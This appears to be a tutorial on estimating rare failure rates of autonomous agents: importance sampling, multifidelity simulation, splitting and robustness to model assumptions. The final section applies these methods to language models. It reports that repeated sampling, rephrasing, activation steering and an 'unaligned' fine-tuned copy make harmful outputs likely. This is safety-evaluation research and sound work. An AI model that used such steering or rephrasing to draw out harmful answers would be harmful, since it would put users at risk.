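| p(x)V(x) | 91% | 910,000 |

In the last row, the tester draws safer starts so rarely that each rare failure from one has a thousand times the weight of a failure from a risky start. If the start fully determines the outcome, V is always 0 or 1, so the square root makes no difference and the rule gives the ideal adversary again.

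### When versions fail in different ways

The predictor works only if the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final one, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an update stops the aircraft from failing to the right but makes it fail to the left. A proposal built from the old log still pushes the aircraft right, so the tests contain no failures and the estimated failure rate is zero.

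As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues had their predictor for the humanoid compare each start with the most similar starts from training and raise the predicted risk if none was close. As a second precaution, they suggest using half of the runs for plain Monte Carlo and taking its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but choosing between two estimates after seeing them can bias the result.

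Replaying the starts that caused failures in training is simpler than using the predictor but less dependable. For the humanoid, replaying took a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure, compared with 33 for the predictor, and replay found no failures for one of the five agents. An agent can learn to handle the particular starts it trained on and still fail from similar ones.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, reuse the adversary from earlier tests rather than the data. They combine the value functions from those tests using learned weights. Their method can also learn a mapping between the old system's states and disturbances and the new one's, which helped even when the two systems had substantially different failure modes. In grid worlds and driving scenes, the method reduced the training needed to find failures, but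 it does not by itself estimate the failure rate.

### Building the proposal in a cheap simulator

A simulator can be made faster by using longer time steps, simpler physics or no graphics. *Multifidelity importance sampling* (Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues, 2016) describes a method of the same name in which the tester looks for failures in the faster simulator, fits a proposal to them, and makes the final weighted runs in the full simulator. Only results from the full simulator determine whether a run counts as a failure, so errors in the faster one affect the variance of the estimate but not its average.

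In the gust example, the cross-entropy method took about 3,000 runs to find a good push and another 480 for the estimate. At 47 seconds each, these runs take about 45 hours. If a cheap simulator is a thousand times faster and the agent fails in it under much the same gusts, the 3,000 learning runs take under three minutes. The 480 runs for the estimate still use the original simulator, so the whole procedure takes just over six hours.

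A poor cheap simulator can also lead to more full runs than plain Monte Carlo would need, as Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox warn in *Combining multiple surrogate models to accelerate failure probability estimation*. Testers often have several cheap simulators and cannot tell which is best. The paper's solution is to fit one proposal to each simulator and draw from an equal mixture of the proposals, using the control variates of He and Owen described earlier. With k simulators, the mean squared error is at most k times the error from using the best one alone.

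Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use the derivatives of a low-fidelity model to generate samples. They report lower errors than other methods, especially with many input variables and few runs of the full model. They tested the method on a composite beam and a heat-flow problem, using a trained neural network as the low-fidelity model for heat flow.

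### Paired runs

A cheap simulator can also reduce the error of runs that the tester has already made, if it serves as a control variate. The tester runs n lists of disturbances in both simulators and many more in the cheap one alone. The estimate is

(full failure rate on the n lists) + β × [(cheap failure rate on many lists) − (cheap failure rate on the n lists)]

If the cheap simulator produces unusually many failures on the n lists, those lists were probably harsher than average, and the correction lowers the estimate. The bracketed term averages to zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. With the best β and unlimited runs of the cheap simulator, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two simulators' pass-or-fail results.

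Cheap runs also take time. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, give a formula for the best division of a fixed computing budget. For one cheap simulator whose runs take a fraction r of the time of a full run, the variance is multiplied by

[√(1 − ρ²) + √(rρ²)]²

If ρ is 0.9 and r is 0.001, this is 0.22. At p = 10⁻⁵, the computing time would then fall from the 15 years that plain Monte Carlo needs to a little over three years, compared with six hours for importance sampling with a good push.

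### Why rare failures are hard to correlate

Even a correlation of 0.9 is optimistic. Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that the relevant correlation measures how consistently the two simulators classify the same input as safe or failed, not how closely their raw outputs agree. When both simulators fail at the same low rate, this correlation, ρ, is almost exactly the share of one simulator's failures that also fail in the other.

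Suppose the faster version of the gust simulator produces a final sum strongly correlated with the true one, and both versions give a failure probability of 10⁻⁵.

| Correlation between the final sums | Share of failures in common | Full runs for 10% relative error, with unlimited cheap runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 9.1 million |
| 0.99 | 75% | 4.4 million |
| 0.999 | 92% | 1.5 million |

A typical failure passes the limit by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so a small discrepancy can turn it into a safe run. A consistent error is also a problem. If the cheap simulator makes every sum 9% too small, the sums are still perfectly correlated, but the correlation between failures is only 0.37. The tester can correct this particular error by lowering the failure limit in the cheap simulator.

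The tester also has to estimate β, but paired runs with no failures provide no information about it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that with few real tests, an optimistic choice of β can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often.

Pairing is more useful when the runs come from a good proposal, because failures are then common. *Covariance-free Bi-fidelity Control Variates Importance Sampling for Rare Event Reliability Analysis* (Chakroborty, Dhulipala and Shields, 2024) combines pairing with importance sampling. Kang's *Multifidelity rare event simulation* shows that the same variance formula holds, with ρ now the correlation between the weighted scores under the proposal. If that correlation were 0.8, the gust example would need about 170 full runs instead of 480. Kang also notes that the subtraction can make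 the estimated probability negative.

### Adding corrections

With several simulators of increasing quality, the tester can write the failure probability of the best one as a *telescoping sum*:

p_K = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_K − p_{K−1})

The tester estimates p₁ with many runs of the simulator that needs the least computation, and estimates each difference with paired runs of two neighbouring simulators. This is the basis of *multilevel Monte Carlo*. It works well for averages because neighbouring simulators give similar outputs, so the differences are small.

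For rare failures, a pair of runs contributes to a difference only if the agent fails in one simulator and not the other. In the gust example with sums correlated at 0.99, that happens once in 200,000 runs, about half as often as failure itself. Measuring the last difference precisely enough for a 10% relative error in p would still take about 5 million full runs. The tester therefore also needs a proposal distribution that samples these disagreements more often. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* does this by adding a weighted estimate from a fast learned model to a correction from the full runs, with the samples for both drawn from the same mixture of proposals.

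Splitting can also move from simulators that need little compute to ones that need more as it approaches failure, but a run that passes a level in one simulator may not pass it in the next. The levels are then no longer nested, so the product of conditional probabilities no longer equals the failure probability. *On efficient methods and error bounds for rare event estimation* (Wagner, 2021) avoids this problem by using gradual levels, like those of neural bridge sampling, which give every disturbance a nonzero probability.

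### Splitting on an approximate score

Cérou and colleagues use a different safeguard in their adaptive reduced multilevel splitting. Their approximate score, which is fast to compute, has a bound on its error at every point. The method runs splitting on this score only up to the highest level at which the bounds show that the approximation is good enough. It then draws one of the surviving samples, computes its true score, and uses the result to improve the approximation before the next round.

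Once the samples have reached the true failure region several times, they also start to count towards the estimate. Each sample that truly fails contributes its importance weight, which is the probability of passing the level it came from.

For the same squared error, this took about a tenth as much computation as splitting on the true score. In the hardest test, a heated plate with 25 random material properties overheated with probability 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The method needed 170 to 200 full solutions of the heat equation to converge, plus the few used to build the first approximation.

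The method needed the true scores. In a one-dimensional test, an estimate based on the approximate score alone was far too low, even after many improvements to the approximation. The stopping level also mattered, because more than 40% of the method's estimates were zero when it went too far with a poor approximation. Cérou and colleagues did not test agents, and a tester would rarely have guaranteed error bounds for a driving simulator.

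### Adapting the test to each vehicle

A stand-in for the agent can guide the test just as a stand-in for the simulator can. In the overtaking test described earlier, Yang and colleagues built the adversary from a mixture of three surrogate drivers, then adjusted the mixture to the vehicle under test. Their learner tries the manoeuvres for which the vehicle's estimated crash probability differs most from the surrogates' predictions, then chooses the mixture weights that best fit its estimates.

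One of the vehicles was identical to one of the surrogates, so that surrogate's ideal share was 100%, and the method gave it 95%. Reaching the required precision took 123 million tests in normal traffic, 4.46 million with equal shares and 2.78 million with the adjusted shares, plus 38,000 for the adjustment. A vehicle trained by reinforcement learning matched none of the surrogates and received shares of 65%, 2% and 33%. For that vehicle, the adjustment reduced the tests needed from 5.74 million to 3.67 million.

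Most of the saving therefore came from the variety of the surrogates. Earlier versions of an agent could serve as surrogates too. If all the surrogates miss a danger, adjusting their shares cannot add it. The proof that the learner converges assumes that the surrogates together cover every critical state of the vehicle.

### Pairing simulation with real tests

Recent work treats the real world as the high-fidelity simulator. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replays recorded real drives in simulation to pair each real result with a simulated one. It uses part of the paired data to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one, and the prediction serves as the control variate. In tests on driving and a four-legged robot, this method reached the same confidence as real testing alone with markedly fewer real runs. However, it estimates the average of a performance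 measure and does not focus on the extreme outcomes that matter for rare failures.

X4Val, a later method by Luo and colleagues, does not need pairs, so it can learn from logs of earlier policies, other vehicles and other regions. It trains a neural network on all of these to predict the outcome of a scenario. The estimate is the network's average prediction over many scenarios from the target environment, plus its average prediction error on a set of real tests not used in training. The estimate is unbiased even if the network predicts poorly, as long as both sets of scenarios follow the real distribution. In driving and robot manipulation tasks, X4Val reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, so the same precision would take up to 38.4% fewer real tests.

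When failures are rare, the correction term is based on few or no observed failures. If the new agent fails once in 100,000 real tests, 1,000 tests have a 99% chance of containing no failure. The reported rate then comes entirely from the network's predictions, and the real tests cannot reveal a kind of failure that the network has missed.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses paired systems for the easier task of finding failures. For each candidate scenario, it combines a few predicted results for the target system with many results on nearby scenarios from a proxy that is easier to run. It then uses the combined estimates to choose scenarios for the limited number of tests on the target system.

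## How much does the answer depend on the assumed disturbances?

In the gust example, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵ if the gusts are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 1.1, the failure limit is 4.265/1.1, or 3.88, standard deviations from the centre, and the failure probability is 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. Simulating more runs with the wrong standard deviation makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

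| Change to the gusts | Failure probability, 20 gusts | Failure probability, 2,000 gusts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Standard deviation 10% larger | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Standard deviation 10% smaller | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Correlation of 0.1 between successive gusts | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Correlation of 0.3 between successive gusts | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mean of 0.1 instead of 0 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.58 |

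Correlation is easy to overlook because each gust still looks standard normal. But when gusts tend to push in the same direction as the ones before them, they cancel less often. A correlation of 0.1 between consecutive gusts raises the variance of the sum from 20 to 24.2, the same effect as making every gust 10% stronger. A steady bias matters most in long runs, because its total effect grows in proportion to the number of gusts, while the limit grows only with the square root of that number.

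Rarer failures are more sensitive to the assumed disturbances. If p is 10⁻⁹, a 10% larger standard deviation multiplies it by 25 instead of 5.3. Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021), in *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*, found the same trend in a sum of five normal variables and argue that it is typical of rare events. The failure probability in their example is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ at the central values. When every mean and variance can vary by 10% either way, it ranges from 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the most favourable combination to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the least favourable.

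### Where nominal models come from

For driving, the assumed disturbances usually come from recorded traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues used videos of US highways. A network that only copies recorded moves performs poorly in situations missing from the recordings, so they trained each simulated driver against a second network that tried to tell its driving from a human's. They trained several drivers this way and fitted a normal distribution to the drivers' network weights. Each run draws a new driver from that distribution. Such recordings show how people drive around one another, but not how they react to an autonomous car.

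Other traffic models are simpler. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests a planner with three kinds of traffic. In the first, cars replay their recorded paths and ignore the tested car. In the second, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. The third uses a network trained on human driving.

In aviation, engineers fit encounter models to radar recordings and use them to generate flight paths that bring two aircraft close together. Where data are lacking, engineers use their judgement. For their runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed that the glide angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, and noted that flight records could supply a more accurate model.

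These sources are least informative about the conditions that cause failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 runs, a data set of a few thousand runs will probably contain no example of the disturbances that produce it, so the tester has to extrapolate from ordinary conditions.

The assumed probabilities of extreme disturbances matter most when a single extreme disturbance usually causes the failure. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied sums of random disturbances that exceed a limit with a probability of about 10⁻⁵. They removed the largest 0.1% of values from the distribution of each disturbance. When the distribution was heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common, almost all of the failure probability disappeared, because such sums usually fail through one enormous disturbance and the cut had removed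 those. When disturbances are normally distributed, failures come from many moderate disturbances adding up, so the cut has much less effect. In the gust example, it lowers p by roughly a quarter.

Heavy-tailed disturbances also require far more data than light-tailed ones. With ten disturbances per run, 1,000 recorded values were enough for the light-tailed estimates to scatter around the true value, but the heavy-tailed estimates were still far too low with 100,000. The *bootstrap*, which measures uncertainty by resampling the recorded data, badly understated the error in the heavy-tailed cases because resampling cannot produce a value larger than any on record. Extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory helped somewhat but added its own bias. Huang, Lam and Liu conclude that the most reliable way to handle heavy tails is to collect far more than 1/p observations.

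### Reweighting stored failures

When the nominal model changes but the policy does not, the tester can often reuse old runs. Each stored failure already has an importance weight, and multiplying it by the ratio of the new nominal probability to the old one gives the weight under the new model:

new estimate = (1/N) × Σ F(τ) w(τ) × p_new(τ)/p_old(τ)

Reweighting the stored runs takes no new simulation. Suppose a tester has 480 runs made with a push of 0.954 and wants the failure probability for a standard deviation of 1.1. With 20 gusts per run, the relative error rises only from 10% to 12%. With 200 gusts it is about 95%, and with 2,000 the estimate is useless, because the small mismatch in each gust compounds, as it did for the faulty vertical gusts. If the new standard deviation is 1.41 or more, the estimate's variance is infinite for any run with more than one gust. Reweighting also cannot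 account for kinds of disturbance missing from the stored runs.

The runway test avoids this problem because it has only two inputs. Moss and colleagues apply their learned model to a grid of 250,000 input combinations, and a new nominal model changes only the weight of each combination.

### How sensitive is p to each parameter?

Stored failures also show which parameters of the nominal model matter most. Let θ be one such parameter. Differentiating p = Σ F(τ) p(τ) and dividing by p gives

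(1/p) × dp/dθ = average over failing runs of d ln p(τ)/dθ

For the standard deviation of the gusts, the derivative on the right is the sum of the squared gusts minus 20. This averages 19 among failing runs, so increasing the standard deviation by 1% raises p by about 19%. For the mean, the derivative is the sum of the gusts, which averages 20 among failing runs, so raising the mean from 0 to 0.01 increases p by about 20%. These figures hold only for small changes. Extrapolating linearly to a 10% larger standard deviation would give almost a tripling of p, but p actually rises more than fivefold.

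Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, bound this sensitivity without simulating any failures. Their bound covers every event at least as probable as p:

sensitivity ≤ minimum over α > 0 of [H(α) + ln(1/p)]/α

where H(α) is the logarithm of the nominal average of exp(α × derivative). In the gust example the bound is 21.5 for the mean, close to the true 20, and 47 for the standard deviation, compared with 19. The standard Cramér–Rao bound grows as 1/√p and gives about 1,400 and 2,000. A tester can use the tighter bound to decide which parameters need no further measurement.

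### Adding the uncertainty to the error bar

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, split the variance of an estimate into *simulation uncertainty*, which comes from the limited number of runs, and *input uncertainty*, which comes from the limited data behind the nominal model. If the tester estimates the mean and standard deviation from n recorded gusts and then makes N weighted runs, the sensitivities above give approximately

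relative variance = 583/n + 4.8/N

With 1,000 recorded gusts and 480 runs, the first term is 0.58 and the second is 0.01. The usual error bar includes only the second term and is therefore only 10%, while the full uncertainty is about a factor of two either way. Even infinitely many runs would hardly reduce the full uncertainty. Reducing the input uncertainty to 10% would take about 58,000 recorded gusts, even if the tester knew that the gusts were independent and normally distributed.

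For nominal models too complicated for such a formula, Huang, Arief and colleagues combine the bootstrap with reweighting:

1. Resample the recorded data and refit the nominal model.
2. Reweight the stored runs to the refitted model and calculate a new failure probability.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

They warn that the ratios can become enormous when the parameters are very uncertain, and treat this as a sign that the nominal model is unreliable. But in long runs, the ratios can become enormous even when each parameter is only slightly uncertain. The method assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family the tester is fitting, so it cannot account for a correlation that the family leaves out.

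Merritt and colleagues instead run subset simulation for many sampled sets of parameters and fit a polynomial to the resulting failure probabilities. The polynomial shows how much of the variance in p each parameter causes.

### Worst cases over a set of models

A more cautious tester can consider every model within a certain distance of the nominal one and find the highest failure probability among them. Suppose an alternative model fails with probability q. Its KL divergence from the nominal model is then at least

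q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The alternative that reaches this minimum multiplies the probability of every failing trajectory by q/p and scales down all the safe ones equally. Setting the expression equal to the chosen radius and solving for q therefore gives the worst-case failure probability. For p = 10⁻⁵ and a radius of 0.01, q is about 0.0023 (the first term is then about 0.012 and the second about −0.002), which is over 200 times the nominal failure probability.

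A radius of 0.01 is only just large enough to include a final sum whose standard deviation is 10% larger, and under that model p is only 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. The next table compares several sets of models for the final sum divided by √20, each just large enough to include that model. The *χ² divergence* is the average squared relative change in probability. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

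| Models allowed | Worst-case failure probability | Compared with 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation up to 1.1 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 times |
| Any model with χ² up to 0.023 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 49 times |
| Any model with KL divergence up to 0.0097 | 0.0022 | 220 times |
| Any model with Wasserstein distance up to 0.080 | 0.038 | 3,800 times |

The Wasserstein bound is so high because the worst-case model moves the safe runs nearest the limit just across it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization as a Scalable Framework to Characterize Extreme Value Distributions* (2024) gives a formula for this worst case that needs only the nominal distribution of each run's distance from failure. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) shows that for heavy-tailed models, the extreme tail of this bound depends only on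 the radius and on how the tester measures distance, not on the nominal tail.

*On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) also criticises KL bounds. The set of models within a KL bound includes some with unrealistically heavy tails, however small the radius, and Blanchet and Murthy call the resulting worst cases "neither useful nor interesting". They prefer a related family of divergences that, like χ², penalises large increases in probability more strongly.

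Most of these bounds are too loose to be useful estimates of the failure rate. The worst-case model makes the gust sequences that cause failure more common and leaves everything else almost unchanged, as if the weather were designed to defeat this controller. Restricting the set to physically plausible models makes the bound far more informative, but the tester then has to justify the restriction. Birghila and colleagues describe a compromise in which the model must match the data in the centre of the distribution and only the shape of its tail may vary.

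It is more useful to run the same calculation in reverse and find how wrong the nominal model can be before the agent breaks its requirement. Suppose the aircraft may fail at most once in 10,000 runs. If the gusts are independent and normal, their standard deviation can be up to 15% larger than assumed. If the true model can be any model within a KL radius of the nominal one, the radius has to stay below 0.00014, which corresponds to a standard deviation only 1.2% larger. An engineer can compare the 15% with wind measurements.

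### When plausible models disagree

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested one driving planner in the same scenes with several traffic models, for eight seconds per scene. The rate of collisions involving the tested car was 1.5% when the other cars replayed their recorded paths, 2.3% when they followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and 8.9% with a learned model whose cars did not react during the run. It was 1.45% with the paper's own learned model, whose cars did react. Sampling error is a smaller concern here because these collisions are not rare, but the choice of traffic model still changes the rate by a factor of six.

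The assumed traffic can also change which planner scores higher. On the benchmark's hard scenes, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 75.2 and the learned Diffusion Planner 68.8 when traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model. With the learned, reactive traffic, the scores were 67.3 and 75.7. PDM-Closed builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, and the learned traffic is a diffusion model, so each planner did better among cars that drive somewhat like itself. *MDG* (2025) reports a milder case, in which the Diffusion Planner led another learned planner, GameFormer, by 5.3 points in replayed traffic but by only 0.9 when the cars reacted. These scores combine safety with progress and other qualities, so they do not prove that a ranking by rare failures would reverse.

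Some engineers trust only comparisons between agents, because an error in the nominal model affects both agents and largely cancels. This works when the agents fail under the same disturbances. Suppose a second controller tolerates a final sum of 4.5 × √20 instead of the first controller's 4.265 × √20. The first controller fails 2.9 times as often as the second under the nominal model and 2.5 times as often with gusts 10% stronger, although the stronger gusts raise both failure rates more than fivefold.

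The cancellation fails to hold when the agents have different weaknesses. For example, a second controller might withstand any total drift but fail if a single gust exceeds 4.75, which happens in 2 × 10⁻⁵ of runs, twice the original controller's failure rate. A correlation of 0.1 between successive gusts raises the original's failure rate to 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ but barely changes the second's, so the ranking reverses. Comparisons between agents therefore need the same sensitivity checks as absolute failure rates.

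Comparing agents also cannot show whether the better one is safe enough. That decision requires a limit on the crash rate, often the rate for human drivers. The human rate comes from real roads and the agent's from a simulator, so errors in the simulated traffic do not cancel. Measuring both on real roads would avoid the problem but, as described earlier, would take far too much driving.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues for calculating absolute failure rates from parts that engineers can measure. In its example, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian, which cuts the data required by a factor of 100. If each sensor misses a pedestrian with probability m, independently of the others, the system misses with probability about 3m². A target of 10⁻⁵ then allows m to be 0.0018, which a tester can verify with about 1,650 trials per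 sensor without a miss. Testing the whole system directly would take 300,000. This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. If one in a hundred of a sensor's misses has a cause, such as fog, that blinds all three, the system's failure rate rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

An absolute failure rate is therefore credible only as a range across the models consistent with the data, and only for the conditions those models cover. Even the formal proof for the MountainCar controller, described earlier, held only for a starting velocity of exactly zero. Sinha and colleagues warn that gaps between the simulated and real distributions can lead to overconfidence. They suggest monitoring deployed systems for conditions outside the nominal model, and call on regulators and industry to standardise the conditions that tests of each task should cover.

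## Do these methods work for language-model agents?

For vehicles and aircraft, the nominal model is an assumption about the outside world. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. If the tester treats these draws as the disturbances, the nominal model consists of those probabilities, which are known exactly for a fixed prompt.

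The other terms carry over easily. Each token is a step, the text so far is the state, and the finished output is the trajectory. For an agent that runs code or edits files, a whole tool call can count as one step, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The state then also includes everything the tools can change.

The nominal model still depends on the operator's settings, such as *temperature*, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If one token is 100,000 times less likely than another at temperature 1, it is about 14 million times less likely at 0.7. A failure rate measured at one temperature therefore doesn't apply at another.

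### Random outputs and varying prompts

A model can fail because of an unlucky draw of tokens or because of an unusual prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the draw matters, using five safety-trained models and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1.

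Rephrasing a request can also change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues often saw changes this large when they had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate went from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The lower estimate comes from only 1,000 weighted samples and may be much too low, but the higher one is large enough to check by ordinary sampling.

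An agent's failure rate in deployment is the average over all the prompts that users send, so a few prompts can dominate it. Suppose the agent fails with probability 10⁻⁸ on 999 of every 1,000 prompts and with probability 0.01 on the other one. The average is about 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from that one prompt, so measuring the other 999 more precisely would barely improve the estimate.

### What is easier and what is harder

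Importance sampling needs exact probabilities, and a tester with access to the model's weights can compute them for any text. Splitting needs a complete snapshot of the run, and for a model without tools the text so far is enough. Runs can also be fast. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, writes ten tokens in 0.0046 seconds. At that speed, the 10¹¹ plain runs needed for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would take about 15 years on one graphics processor, compared with 150,000 years for the truck simulator.

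The first difficulty is the number of possible outputs. GPT-2 Small chooses among 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ different outputs of ten tokens. Many failures also have no natural score for how close the agent is to failing. An agent either deletes important data or doesn't, and a half-finished output may not show which will happen.

Another language model usually judges which outputs are failures, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, a true failure rate of 10⁻⁶ will appear to be about 10⁻⁴.

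### An altered copy of the model as the proposal

Yang and colleagues use a copy of the model with slightly different weights as the proposal. Because the copy is itself a language model, it can respond to the whole text so far, and its probabilities are as easy to compute as the original's. They call the method *Iterative Unalignment*. It trains a small set of added weights as follows:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
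2. Calculate a *surrogate* S for each output, a smooth measure of how strongly the copy leans towards the failure.
3. Calculate a penalty R for how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's.
4. Adjust the added weights to increase the average of S − λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Update λ and repeat, for 300 rounds in all.
6. Freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs from it, and estimate the failure probability with the usual importance weights.

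The surrogate guides training but does not define the failure. If the failure is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability that the copy gives this word at each step. This surrogate can guide training even when the word has never appeared. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the delete command alone. That surrogate would also favour harmless attempts to delete data without the extra permissions, which wastes some samples. A surrogate that favours only some of the ways to fail is more dangerous, because the copy may almost never produce the others.

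The penalty is the reverse KL divergence, added up over the steps:

R = Σ KL(copy's next-token probabilities ‖ original's next-token probabilities)

Each term covers the whole vocabulary, so a step provides information about tokens that the copy did not draw. The χ² term in the variance formula would be a more direct penalty, but estimates of it from small batches are often too low. Reverse KL is easier to measure because it depends on outputs that the copy produces often. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL cannot recover a failure mode the surrogate misses.

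λ rises when the effective sample size divided by the number of samples is below a target, which holds the copy closer to the original, and falls when this ratio is above the target. Until a tenth of the batch fails, the ratio covers all outputs and its target is 0.005. After that, the ratio covers only the failures and its target is 0.1.

### Results on more than 300 events

The tests covered 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters). In 246 of them, the "failure" was a particular token appearing somewhere in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose these harmless events because they could check the answers.

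The check uses ordinary runs and records, at each step until the target token appears, the probability that the next token is the target. The expected sum of these probabilities over a run is exactly the probability that the token appears. Every run adds to the estimate, even if the token never appears, so about a million runs measured a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 1.3%. A tester therefore wouldn't need the altered copy for these events. They are used to test a method meant for failures that can't be measured this way.

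The table gives the number of GPT-2 runs needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column compares total computing time, including training.

| Event | Probability | Plain runs | Runs of the altered copy | Speed-up in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token appears within 50 (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 |
| Three tokens appear in a set order within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
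| Three tokens appear in any order within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three tokens appear in a set order within 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average speed-up on GPT-2 was above 800 at all three lengths and every accuracy level shown. With 50 tokens, this meant about 37 minutes of computing instead of 25 days. The speed-up was much smaller for events that need several tokens, and in the last row training took more time than it saved. Real failures are likely to resemble these events more than single tokens, so safety testers will probably see speed-ups much smaller than 800.

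For the remaining 63 events, a classifier scored the text for profanity. In one case, 64 runs of the altered copy gave an estimate as accurate as one from about 35,000 plain runs. But the rarest of these events had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which plain Monte Carlo can still measure on a small model.

### Steering the model's activations

Angell and colleagues build their proposal without training the model. They average the model's internal activations separately over harmful and harmless examples, then add the difference between the averages to the activations while the model writes, which pushes it towards harmful answers. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can draw each token from a mixture of the steered and original models. They can also stop steering after a set number of tokens, which makes all later ratios in the weight equal to 1.

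A version of the cross-entropy method chooses the strength of the push, the mixing share and the stopping point, using a tenth of the requests. These settings are then used for every request. The estimates matched plain Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method also estimated how often two models flatter the user or make up facts in reply to ordinary questions.

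The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, which would contain one failure on average if the failure probability were 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference value was zero. Their comparison therefore supports the method for probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and above, but the much smaller estimates remain unchecked. Building the push also requires examples of the failure, and these may not exist for a failure nobody has seen.

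### Splitting a text into several continuations

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting. All tokens come from the original model. At regular checkpoints, the method sorts the partial texts into groups and gives each group about the same number of copies, which share the group's total weight equally. For example, if two of 100 equally weighted texts form a group, their combined weight is 0.02, and if the group then gets 25 copies, each has a weight of 0.0008. The estimate is the total weight of the texts that end in failure, and it is unbiased however the tester forms the groups.

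A good group contains texts with similar chances of failing. The failure score is a poor indicator of those chances early on, so Liu and colleagues first group texts by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later.

*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* also copies promising partial texts, but it learns a function to identify them. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version for language models. The learned "twist" function is used like the failure value function, so that each partial text appears as often as it would at the start of complete texts from the target distribution.

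Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a small story-writing model. A failure was a toxic story, which the model produced with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. The first row is a prediction from the formula for plain Monte Carlo.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo (predicted) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
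| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Steered activations | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Splitting, grouped by score | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Splitting, grouped by activations, then score | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

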